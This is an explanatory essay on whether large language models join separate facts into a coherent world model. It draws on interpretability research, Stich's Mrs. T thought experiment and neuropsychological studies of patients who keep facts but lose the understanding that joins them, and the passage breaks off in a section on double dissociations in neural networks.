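# Do large language models join separate facts into a coherent model of the world?

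## What would it take for separate facts to form a model of the world?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state a vast number of facts about geography, chemistry, law and most other subjects. Researchers disagree about whether those facts form something like a single picture of the world inside the model, a loose collection, or something in between. A metro illustrates the problem on a small scale. Suppose one person has memorised every pair of adjacent stations and another has the map. Both can immediately say which stations are next to Central. If Central closes, the person with the map can see a way around it, while the person with the list has only separate pairs and would have to join them to find a route.

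The list of pairs contains enough information for anyone to draw the network. But someone who has only memorised the list lacks integration, the joining of separately learned facts so that each can affect inferences and actions that involve the others. (According to belief holism, a view in philosophy, a person may not hold a belief at all without enough of these links.) The opposite is fragmentation, in which a mind or model holds its information in parts that are available for some tasks and not for others.

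### How a language model holds information

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship". During training, the network receives the start of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text, then usually train the model further. In one common method, human reviewers compare pairs of answers, and a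 second network learns to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

A language model can use knowledge in its weights, which comes from training, and knowledge in its context, which is the current text, including the user's question and any documents pasted in with it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that nobody retrains the model, which goes on answering "Warsaw". That answer comes from its weights. If a news report about the move is added to the context, the same model can answer "Kraków" without any change to its weights. A test of integration has to specify where the facts were, because two facts in one prompt may be much easier to combine than two facts from separate training documents.

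Text passes through a stack of layers in the network, and each layer produces long lists of numbers. These numbers are the network's internal activity, and they differ for every text, while the weights stay fixed. We can treat each list as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where positions can be near or far apart. In a 2021 experiment that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues gave language models prompts with colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and compared the resulting positions with a standard coordinate scheme for colours. Although the models had learned from text alone, the two arrangements matched modestly, and more closely than chance would explain.

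To find such information, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier or regression that they train to read one thing out of a network's internal activity. They record the activity on many inputs, fit the probe to some of the recordings and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, so they can only weight the recorded values and add them up. This restriction is useful because, as Melanie Mitchell (2025) explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself from activity that holds little more than a compressed copy of the input. Researchers would then credit the network with work that the probe had done.

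Even a good linear probe can't show whether the information affects the output. Researchers test this by causal intervention, which means editing the network's internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites a classic case from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

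### What counts as a world model

A world model here means an internal structure that mirrors how things in some domain relate and that a system uses to predict or act. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025). In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward, the term has a narrower engineering sense. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes a large network that learns to model a game environment and a small controller that learns to act with its help. The designers of that system built the model in and know where it is. Nobody built one into a language model, so the question is whether training produced one anyway.

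That is still loose. Li and colleagues made it testable, and their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera, α, turns the state of the room into input; the network's early layers, f₁, turn the input into internal activity; the later layers turn that activity into commands to the motors. The candidate world model is the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. Let φ be the rule that takes the real room to the floor plan, and g a probe that takes internal activity to the floor plan. The network contains the model if, for every state w of the room,

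φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

at least to a good approximation. There are two ways to arrive at the floor plan, by surveying the room or by probing the network, and they have to agree. Both φ and g must be simple, since a sufficiently elaborate g could extract almost anything.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if an equally simple probe fails to find it in the raw input. Tables of which words tend to occur together already contain a rough geography, so finding the coordinates of cities inside a language model does not yet show that the network learned anything beyond what was in its input. The world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output; otherwise the task more or less forced the network to form it. It is *causal* if it determines some feature of the output, as the unit in the review network determined tone. It may also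 be only *local*, meaning that the network uses it for some kinds of input but not others.

Good performance alone does not meet this definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Other researchers judge by behaviour, such as whether a network that gives directions around Manhattan can still give usable ones when streets close.

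Philosophers had been asking a closely related question about when a structure in the head represents a structure in the world. Nicholas Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) sets two conditions. The internal structure must match the domain, meaning that relations among its parts preserve relations among the things outside, and the system must use that match. A match isn't enough by itself because matches are everywhere. In one of Shea's examples, neurons might differ slightly in colour, and under some pairing of neurons with nearby objects, the shades might line up with a relation among the objects. But nothing in the brain responds to the shades. By contrast, each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly when the rat is in one location. Cells for adjacent places excite one another strongly, and in several models of route planning the brain uses those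 links to find the shortest path to a goal.

Williams splits Shea's condition of use into two parts. Processing must respond to the relations inside the structure, and the system must succeed at its tasks because those relations match the world. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not explain the frog's success in catching flies. Similarly, the language models in the colour experiment may rely on an internal layout that mirrors how people use colour words, and its resemblance to the colours themselves may be a by-product.

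Some evidence suggests that processing responds to internal relations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, whose 2024 experiment Williams reports, found that language models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a list of numbers to their internal activity. When they took the list that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing "China", the output became "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases.

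The two accounts overlap, but Shea's is stricter about whether facts are joined together, which is what matters for the metro. Li and colleagues would count the unit in the review network as a causal world model, although it represents only one quantity and joins no facts together. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea (2023) also warns against confusing structural representation with an orderly family of signals, in which similar signals stand for similar things, as when similar firing rates stand for similar numbers of items.

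Definitions also differ in how much a model must be able to do. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as an example. The lowest level is a lookup table, which returns memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can also show the planets' future positions relative to one another. Only a simulator that includes gravity can work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Someone can therefore accept that a language model has maps of the world without accepting that it has a simulator.

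Much of the argument about world models conflates three questions: whether a system contains the structure, whether it uses it, and whether it uses the same structure across tasks. A metro passenger can own a map and never use it. Or she can plan every journey from the map but answer questions about fares, lifts and closures from unrelated lists, in which case she uses the map but her knowledge of the metro is still not joined together. Neither Li's definition nor Shea's conditions require the structure to be shared across tasks, so a network could satisfy both in a hundred domains with no link between any two of them.

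People keep many simplified models of the world and switch between them, so unity should not require a single model at one level of detail. As David Manheim (2023) remarks in *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, everything is physics in principle, but nobody could choose a restaurant by simulating particles. Manheim considers understanding when and how to use each simplified model part of having a coherent world model.

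### The main positions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that language models have no world models at all. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus (2025) defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. His standard examples are databases and the physics engines of video games. One cannot open a language model and point to the place where it stores everything about a given person, or to the procedure that updates the entry. His main example is chess, where he writes that the sentences ChatGPT can produce about the game "never translate into an integrated whole". ChatGPT told him correctly, with a full explanation, that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game that a reader sent him.

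Those games come from 2025 systems. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the AI model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing", but credited much of it to Alpöge's guidance and judged that current AI could not have done it alone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is as blunt as Marcus about language models. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in April 2026 that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" through their command of language.

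In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a more tentative version of the doubt. He imagines that someone photographs small pieces of a world map, puts the photographs in a bag and forgets the map. He thinks a human-like mind would assemble the pieces, while a language model "just has the big bag of disconnected pictures". In his view, the model can chain three or four of them to answer a question, but it would never look at the whole and think of continental drift, or notice that the pieces cannot all fit together. He has seen something like this in mathematical proofs, where a model defines a symbol one way and later relies on an incompatible meaning. Wentworth describes this as his view with his "skeptic hat" on. He grants that larger models assemble larger consistent chunks, and he is not confident that the difference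 from people will last.

Other researchers think the structures inside these networks are real models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that text is a "projection of the world", and that a network trained to predict it well "learns a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of what lies behind the text. Quanta Magazine counts Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah in the same camp, though it concludes that today's systems hold disconnected rules of thumb. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain team, says in his letter *Does AI Understand the World?* that language models build "sufficiently complex models of the world" for him to say that they understand it to some extent. He was persuaded by a small network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, and whose internal activity encoded the state of the board.

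Others expect the answer to depend on the domain and the task. Mitchell finds some evidence for world models in networks that learned one narrow domain, such as Othello, chess or mazes, but no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models generally. Li and colleagues speculate that in general-purpose systems a local model "is the most we can hope to find". Manheim similarly holds that language models contain many implicit models of the world, but stresses that together they amount to "a bunch of fragments".

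Most of these writers compare models with people, but not everyone accepts that standard. Barenholtz (2026) argues in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* that brains don't hold a world model either, because their purpose is to produce useful behaviour and a stand-in for the world would be an unnecessary extra step. Several readers of Wentworth's post made the more modest objection that people also have a lot of knowledge they haven't joined together. One of them had assumed, in a strategy game, that equal amounts of extra food and extra industry were worth about the same, and that equal percentage increases were too. These assumptions contradict each other at the usual levels of food and industry, but he played for dozens of hours before he noticed.

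## Can people keep facts and lose the understanding that joins them?

The strategy-game player who relied on two incompatible assumptions about food and industry could correct himself once he noticed the conflict. Some people with a brain disease, an injury or a genetic condition have gaps in their knowledge that they can't close by paying attention. They can state many facts but can't explain them, combine them or say what they mean. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is missing while another survives. Philosophers have used such cases to ask what it takes to believe something, and clinical researchers have measured what the patients can still do.

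### Mrs. T and President McKinley

Stephen Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she still recounted it and explained its effects on the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail. She first forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting, and later could not say what a president does or who George Washington was. A few weeks before her death, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she replied that he "was assassinated". But she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, whether an assassinated person dies, or what dying is. When Stich asked his original question again, she gave the same answer.

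Did she believe, at that point, that McKinley was assassinated? Almost everyone Stich asked said no.

Stich uses this answer against a particular theory of belief. According to the theory, a belief is a sentence stored in the brain, and two people share a belief if their stored sentences would interact in the same way with other mental states, perceptions and actions. Philosophers call such a theory "narrow" because it defines beliefs only by what is inside the person. The theory identifies a belief by its causal potential, whatever else the person believes. Suppose Otto believes that all men are mortal but has never heard of Socrates. He has never concluded that Socrates was mortal, though he would if he learned that Socrates was a man. Under the theory, Otto therefore has the same belief as people who have drawn the conclusion.

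Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Before her illness, Mrs. T believed that McKinley was assassinated, and her brain stored a sentence to that effect.
2. The illness erased most of her other stored sentences, but it spared this one and her ability to reason.
3. The sentence therefore kept its causal potential. If someone could restore her other memories, it would again lead her to conclude that McKinley is dead.
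4. If causal potential settles which belief a person has, Mrs. T still believed that McKinley was assassinated.
5. By ordinary standards she did not believe it, because nobody can believe it without any idea of what assassination or death is.
6. Ordinary standards must therefore depend on something besides causal potential, namely the other beliefs that surround the sentence.

The conclusion is a form of belief holism. The second step of the argument is a stipulation, since Stich says he tells the story "in a somewhat idealized way", setting aside Mrs. T's other cognitive problems and supposing that she had a more or less pure loss of memory. He also presents the conversation as "something like" what took place. Her case is best read as a thought experiment about a real person, not as evidence that a disease can leave one sentence intact while deleting the rest.

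Stich finds weaker versions of the same intuition in people with plenty of other beliefs. He imagines that future scientists express a deep part of their theory with the sentence "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers", and that this sentence somehow gets into the head of Paul, who is alive today. Paul may sometimes say it aloud, but few people would credit him with the scientists' belief. A more familiar example is Stich's eight-year-old son, who asserts that E = mc². If the boy goes on to study physics, he will use the same formula to express a very different belief. The sentence stored in his head need not change much, as long as he acquires many other beliefs around it.

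### Does the case show that belief is holistic?

A defender of the causal theory can accept the fourth step and reject the fifth. They can say that Mrs. T kept her belief but lost everything that would have let her use it, and that ordinary speech is a poor guide to how minds work. Stich doesn't treat intuitions as decisive either. He writes that negative data "hardly ever suffice to scuttle a theory", and that people's intuitions about what someone believes can change when the question is worded a little differently. His larger aim was to show that the everyday concept of belief has no place in a developed science of the mind, so he needed that concept to clash with the causal theory.

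One can also accept the intuition that Mrs. T no longer believed McKinley was assassinated without accepting holism, the claim that every belief depends on all the others. Mrs. T had lost even the link between assassination and death. If she had forgotten only the length of a president's term, nobody would have concluded that she had lost her belief about McKinley. Perhaps a belief depends on a few closely related beliefs, and changes to the rest make no difference. The case supports this weaker claim much better than it supports holism.

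Another reply is that belief comes in degrees. Mrs. T's memory faded over years, and it would be odd to look for the day on which her belief disappeared. Stich finds a similar uncertainty when he supposes that the future scientists agree with us that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, although their theory of hydrogen is radically different from ours. He says the question of whether they share our belief about the airship has "a distinct 'yes and no' feel". In the following chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, he proposes that we describe another person's belief by relating it to one we might express ourselves in the same words. If that comparison is a matter of resemblance, it can hold to a greater or lesser extent. Mrs. T's state resembled ours closely in 1901 and gradually became less like it, until there was hardly any resemblance left.

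The argument also depends on what people would say, which philosophers usually judge by informally polling friends and colleagues. Hewson, in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*, asked 150 people (15 psychology students and 135 who replied by e-mail) to read short stories and judge whether two characters had the same belief. In one story, taken from Stich, Tom lives today and has heard a few things about President Eisenhower, always under the nickname "Ike". Dick, in Victorian England, has heard the same things about a different politician also called "Ike". Each says that Ike was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. Stich expected people to judge the beliefs different because they are about different men. Hewson concluded that people tend to judge such beliefs the same, which fits a narrow account. The participants' answers also depended on what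 they were told about the characters' past beliefs.

Hewson's result is a good reason to be careful with Stich's "just about everyone", but she did not ask about Mrs. T. Whether a belief depends on the man it is about is a separate question from whether it depends on the beliefs around it, so it would be worth putting the McKinley case to a similar sample. Integration matters here whatever "believe" turns out to require, because even a theorist who credits Mrs. T with the belief has to admit that she could not infer from it that McKinley was dead.

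### Concepts that lose their shape

Stich says only that people like Mrs. T suffer from degenerating brain tissue. One disease that resembles his description is semantic dementia, in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* describes it as a variant of frontotemporal dementia in which the anterior (front) parts of both temporal lobes shrink.

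*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* reviews studies in which the patients sorted typical members of a category more accurately than unusual ones. They also misclassified some things because of shared features, for instance classing butterflies as birds. Their drawings tended to leave out distinctive features and include features that most members of the category have.

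In *Coherent concepts are computed in the anterior temporal lobes*, Lambon Ralph, Sage and colleagues (2010) attribute such errors to the way the brain builds concepts. Different regions hold what an object looks like, sounds like and is called. Adding up these features does not produce a concept, because things of different kinds can look alike and things of the same kind can look different. On this account, the brain also needs a store of information, not tied to any one sense, that represents things of the same kind as similar. The patients with semantic dementia became more influenced by superficial similarity and less by conceptual similarity. In a follow-up, *At the edge of semantic space*, the same group found that the breakdown depended on how typical an item was and how severe the disease had become, but not on the modality of the information.

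Those studies concern concepts that patients had acquired before they fell ill. Hoffman, Evans and Lambon Ralph (2014), in *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge*, tested whether patients could form new concepts by teaching them to sort abstract figures into two categories. The members of each category had a family resemblance, but no single feature reliably identified the category, so patients had to combine several. They could not do this and relied on individual features instead.

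Some researchers dispute the role these studies give to the anterior temporal lobes. In *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, patients' trouble with naming was strongly correlated with shrinkage at the tip of the temporal lobe, but their trouble understanding words was more strongly correlated with shrinkage further back. The paper concludes that damage to the left anterior temporal lobe impairs naming but not conceptual knowledge. The dispute is mostly about which brain regions are involved, and both sides agree that people with the disease suffer a profound loss of knowledge.

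Semantic dementia raises a difficulty for the second step of Stich's argument. He imagined a screen on which most sentences vanish while one stays sharp. In these patients the concepts themselves blur, and "assassinated" would presumably blur along with "dead" and "killed". If something like this happened to the real Mrs. T, her words about McKinley had lost most of their causal potential, and the theory Stich attacks would be compatible with her no longer believing them.

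### Knowing about animals without a theory of life

A person can also know what a dog is and still lack the ideas that organise her facts about dogs. In *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, Johnson and Carey (1998) studied this in people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually causes mild to moderate intellectual disability but leaves vocabulary relatively strong. One 21-year-old woman with the syndrome had read and enjoyed several vampire novels. She explained that a vampire climbs into ladies' bedrooms at night and sinks his teeth into their necks. When the researchers asked why vampires do this, she was taken aback, thought for a long time and answered, "Vampires must have an inordinate fondness for necks." She had learned details from the books without forming the idea of a creature between life and death that feeds on blood.

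Johnson and Carey distinguish two kinds of learning. In enrichment, a child adds facts to the concepts she already has, such as the name of another animal. In conceptual change, she builds new concepts. Carey argues that preschool children think of animals mainly as things that behave, with people as the model, and that they understand death as going away or falling asleep. Over the following years, children come to think of the body as a machine that keeps an animal alive, of death as the breakdown of that machine, and of plants and animals as living things. Other psychologists held that children reach this understanding by enrichment alone. If they were right, nobody should have a ten-year-old's factual knowledge but a much younger child's concepts.

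The study compared ten people with Williams syndrome, aged 10 to 32 (average 24), with two groups of children. The older group had ten children, just under ten years old on average, each matched to one participant with the syndrome by mental age, as measured by a vocabulary test. The younger group had nine six-year-olds.

Some tasks needed only the concepts that preschool children have. The participants listed all the animals they could think of, and said whether dogs, birds and worms breathe, have babies, hear and have hearts. Other tasks needed the theory that children develop later. The participants judged which things are alive, explained what happens when someone dies, and said whether a goat dressed up as a sheep had become a sheep. The researchers also told them that dogs have a "golgi" inside them and asked whether people have one too.

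| Task | Williams syndrome | Matched children | Six-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals named | 14.4 | 14.8 | 8.0 |
| Bodily properties ascribed to dogs, birds and worms | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| Lifeless objects judged not alive | 53% | 86% | 83% |
| Understanding of death (−1 to 2) | −0.7 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| New organ extended from dogs to people | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| Animal in costume keeps its species (1 to 3) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

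In the first two rows, the people with Williams syndrome score about the same as the matched children. In the other rows they score lower, at about the level of the six-year-olds or below. On the death scale, −1 means describing death as absence or sleep, and 2 means describing it as the end of processes such as breathing. The participants with the syndrome had plenty of other information about death. Half of them mentioned that the body decays, against 40% of the matched children, and 70% mentioned heaven, also against 40%. One 32-year-old man spoke at length about burial, cremation and the wishes of the family, and called death "a different part of life", but he never mentioned that the body stops working.

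The participants with Williams syndrome could draw new inferences, not just recite facts, as long as they started from people. When the researchers said that people have an "omentum" inside them, these participants extended it to other animals, and withheld it from lifeless things, as well as the matched children did. But only two of the ten would reason from dogs to people. This makes sense if they regarded people as the model for all animals, because someone who regards people as one kind of animal has no reason to treat the two directions differently.

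Someone who has learned an isolated fact can appear to understand the subject, as one woman's answers show. She judged that plants and animals were alive and that nothing else was, as adults do. But 62% of her reasons were about an object's existence, usefulness or activities, or were irrelevant, compared with 9% for matched children who gave the same judgements. Her account of death did not mention how the body works. Johnson and Carey concluded that she had almost certainly just learned that people call only plants and animals "alive". They could tell only because they had tested the same idea in several ways. Across the seven measures of the later theory, no participant with the syndrome reached the advanced level on more than two, while seven of the ten matched children reached it on three or more.

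The sample was small. The question about which things are alive also hardly separated the older children from the six-year-olds, so it's a weak test of a theory that children are supposed to build between those ages. Johnson and Carey consider whether the participants may have lacked particular facts that help children build the theory, such as facts about plants or what the organs do. They predicted that further tests would rule this out but had not yet run them. They also allow that people with Williams syndrome may have trouble with causal explanation in general, even when it requires no new concepts.

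Later work with children supports the idea that the two kinds of learning draw on partly different abilities. In *Specifying the domain-general resources that contribute to conceptual construction*, Tardiff, Bascandziev and colleagues (2020) tested 83 five- and six-year-olds. Children who were better at switching between rules and suppressing a wrong response had made more progress towards a theory of living things, even when the researchers controlled for how many facts the children had already learned and how readily they learned new ones. Working memory and general reasoning ability did not predict progress. The paper also cites an earlier training study in which vocabulary predicted how well children learned isolated facts about animals but not how far they got with the theory, while switching and suppression predicted progress with the theory but not fact learning. These are correlations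 in healthy children, so they can't establish why adults with Williams syndrome stop where they do.

Mrs. T once had the knowledge that gave her sentence its meaning. Adults with Williams syndrome seem never to have built this theory, despite decades of talking and reading about animals, so the word "lose" does not quite fit them.

### Understanding each relation but not both together

Some patients understand each statement they are given but cannot work out what two of them imply together. *A System for Relational Reasoning in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Waltz et al., 1999) compared patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with patients of similar IQ who had damage to the anterior temporal lobes. *Relational Integration in the Human Brain* (Holyoak and Monti, 2020) describes the two tasks. In one, patients had to order a set of names from tallest to shortest,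 using cards that each gave the relative heights of two people. If Beth is taller than Carol on one card and Ann is taller than Beth on another, a patient has to combine both cards to place Ann above Carol. In the other task, patients completed a grid of geometric shapes that changed in a regular way along its rows and columns.

The researchers varied how many relations a patient had to consider at once. On both tasks, patients with prefrontal damage generally did well when a problem required no relation or one, but did no better than chance when it required two. The temporal patients were almost as accurate as healthy people of the same age at every level. But the prefrontal patients did better than the temporal patients on tests of memory for events and of general knowledge, such as naming things. This pattern, in which each group is weak where the other is strong, is called a double dissociation,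 and it is unlikely to arise simply because one group was more ill than the other. The height problems are especially informative because the prefrontal patients could not put the facts about Ann and Beth together even though the cards were in front of them and they had no need to remember any facts.

Familiar material can hide this weakness. Kollias and McClelland (2013), in *Context, cortex, and associations*, review an experiment in which Morrison and colleagues gave verbal analogies to patients with brain damage. One such problem is to complete "pig is to boar as dog is to" with either "wolf" or "cat". "Wolf" is correct because a boar is a wild relative of a pig, but "cat" is more strongly associated with "dog". Patients with frontal damage did well when the correct word had the stronger association, worse when the two words were equally associated, and worst when the wrong word had the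 stronger association. Patients with temporal damage made more errors overall, but the strength of the associations affected them less. A test in which the obvious word is always correct would therefore make frontal patients look much better at relational reasoning than they are. Kollias and McClelland suggest that the prefrontal cortex maintains the first pair in memory, so that it can influence the choice more than the strongest association does.

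Researchers are less certain about which region combines the relations. Waechter, Goel and colleagues, in *Transitive inference reasoning is impaired by focal lesions in parietal cortex*, tested five patients with damage to the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the very front of the brain, and seven with damage to the parietal cortex, which lies further back. Only parietal damage impaired inferences of the kind in the height task. Holyoak and Monti assign the parietal cortex the job of representing single relations and the rostrolateral area the job of integrating them, and they cite a study in which focal damage to that area on the left side caused specific trouble with analogies. With groups as small as Waechter's, neither result settles the matter. (Frontal damage can also leave someone able to repeat an instruction correctly but unable to act on it at the right moment, as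 happened to a patient whom Chau, Law and colleagues (2025) describe in *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*.)

### Pairs, scenes and streets

In the height task, the person has the facts in front of her. More often, people have to join facts they learned on different occasions, and the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, seems to matter for this. *Scenes, Spaces, and Memory Traces* gives two reasons why the hippocampus became famous. In the 1950s, a patient known as HM developed profound amnesia after surgeons removed tissue from his temporal lobes, including the hippocampi. Just over a decade later, researchers discovered place cells in the hippocampi of rats.

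In 1996 Bunsey and Eichenbaum taught rats to choose odour B after smelling odour A, and later to choose C after smelling B. Rats with damage to the hippocampus learned these pairs as well as healthy rats did. But when the researchers presented A and offered C among the choices, only the healthy rats chose C, apparently because they had linked the two pairs through B. The rats with hippocampal damage also failed when they had to use a pair in reverse, from C back to B.

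Pajkert and colleagues carried out a similar test with people in 2017. Patients with damage in and around the hippocampus learned pairs of objects and faces. Each face was paired with two objects, which connected those objects indirectly. In all four rounds, each with new pairs, the patients remembered the pairs about as well as healthy people. In the first round they were also only slightly worse at choosing the indirectly connected object, but healthy people improved with practice while the patients fell to chance. This is close to the situation of the person who has only the list of metro stations. Because the patients still remembered the pairs, forgetting does not explain their failure to connect the objects. However, their good first round suggests that people have some way of making these links that does not depend on an intact hippocampus.

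Damage to the hippocampus may also prevent people from fitting things into a single imagined space. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked patients with damage to both hippocampi to describe invented scenes. According to *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, the five patients came up with relevant details, but their descriptions were fragmented and lacked spatial coherence. Some patients had noticed the problem themselves. In *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients*, one compares the details to clothes in a wardrobe where "there's nothing to hang them on, so they all fall on the floor", and another says the space "keeps getting squashed".

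That paper also reports a case in which the deficit helps. Healthy people often remember a photograph as showing a little more of the scene than it did, apparently because they extend the scene beyond its edges without meaning to. Patients with hippocampal damage made this error less, so they remembered the photograph more accurately. According to *Shaping the Space*, they could list objects that might lie outside the picture but could not say where these would be in relation to what they had seen.

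Squire and colleagues objected in 2010 after testing patients whose damage appeared limited to the hippocampus. These patients could imagine future events normally, and the researchers suspected that patients who fail also have damage elsewhere. The case reported in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* also counts against a simple link between the hippocampus and imagination, though HC's amnesia dates from early in life, so her brain may have developed another way of doing the task. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* finds only limited evidence that hippocampal damage affects visual and spatial memory more than verbal memory. Some amnesic patients fairly clearly produce the parts of a scene without the layout, but researchers still dispute whether damage to the hippocampus alone is enough to cause this.

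In 2006, Maguire and colleagues described a more practical loss of layout in a London taxi driver who had learned the city's streets decades before an illness damaged both his hippocampi. They had him drive through a detailed computer simulation of central London and compared him with healthy taxi drivers. He still recognised landmarks and knew roughly how they lay in relation to one another. He could drive routes that kept to the main roads, but got lost when a route depended on smaller streets. He was only one patient, but his case shows that knowledge of a layout can survive in part, with the main network usable and much of the detail gone.

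### What each group had lost

These people lack different things, though all of them could be described as knowing facts without understanding them. Patients with semantic dementia lose the meaning of words and objects, and their categories shrink towards the typical cases. Adults with Williams syndrome know what the words mean, at least well enough to reason from people to dogs, but lack the theory that explains why people and dogs have so much in common. The prefrontal patients in Waltz's study could use one relation at a time but failed to draw inferences that required two. Pajkert's patients had the same trouble with pairs learned separately. Hassabis's patients could supply the contents of a scene but did not arrange them in space.

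A patient can lose one of these abilities and keep most of another. The temporal patients scored poorly on general knowledge but could still put strangers in order of height. The taxi driver kept a usable outline of London despite the kind of damage that goes with fragmented scenes in other patients. A question that exposes one loss may therefore miss another. Asking Mrs. T what an assassination is would have been enough to reveal her condition. A patient with prefrontal damage could probably explain what "taller than" means and read out both cards correctly, but would still not know where Ann belongs in the order of height.

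## What can evidence from brain damage tell us about a neural network?

Neuropsychologists usually take a double dissociation, such as the one in Waltz's study, as evidence that two abilities depend on different components of the mind. One could argue the same way about a language model that states a fact and then fails to use it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have been able to check this kind of argument on artificial networks by damaging a network, seeing which abilities fail and then examining how the network worked.

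### How neuropsychologists infer components

Tim Shallice examined the argument in a 1988 book, which he summarised in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*. One of his examples is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for each kind of word, because rare words may simply be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares the patient to someone with a damaged knee who can walk but can't run, although both need the knee. A single dissociation like this is therefore weak evidence for separate components.

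The case is stronger when another patient shows the reverse pattern. The amnesic patient HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. A patient called KF did not fit the theory, because he learned new material normally even though he could recall only the first of two digits. According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), Shallice told Elizabeth Warrington that "this was theoretically impossible" when she described KF to him. Opinion then moved towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

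Davies sets out the assumptions behind this inference. The healthy mind must consist of partly independent components. Damage must remove or impair components without adding new ones or reorganising the rest. All healthy people must have the same components, because the argument combines evidence from different people.

Even then, two patients can appear to show a double dissociation when they differ only in how much damage a single system has suffered. Suppose one system performs two tasks. Mild damage barely affects task 1 but severe damage ruins it, while performance on task 2 declines steadily as damage increases. A mildly affected patient might score 95% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, and a severely affected patient 10% and 30%. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, but the first scores higher than the second on both tasks. Shallice therefore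 looks for a crossover between patients, in which one does significantly better than the other on task 1 and significantly worse on task 2. Different amounts of damage to one system can't produce that, as long as more damage never improves performance.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate components, because other explanations remain possible. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, since each can see where the other can't, but it makes little sense to say that each part of the visual field has its own component. Davies concludes that neuropsychologists look for the best explanation of a double dissociation, as other scientists do with their data.

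### A double dissociation in one network

Some people with brain damage read concrete words, such as "rope", much better than abstract ones, such as "role". *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives the scores of two patients with opposite impairments, a pattern called a double dissociation. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% and 55%. One might well conclude from these scores that the brain has a separate component for each kind of word.

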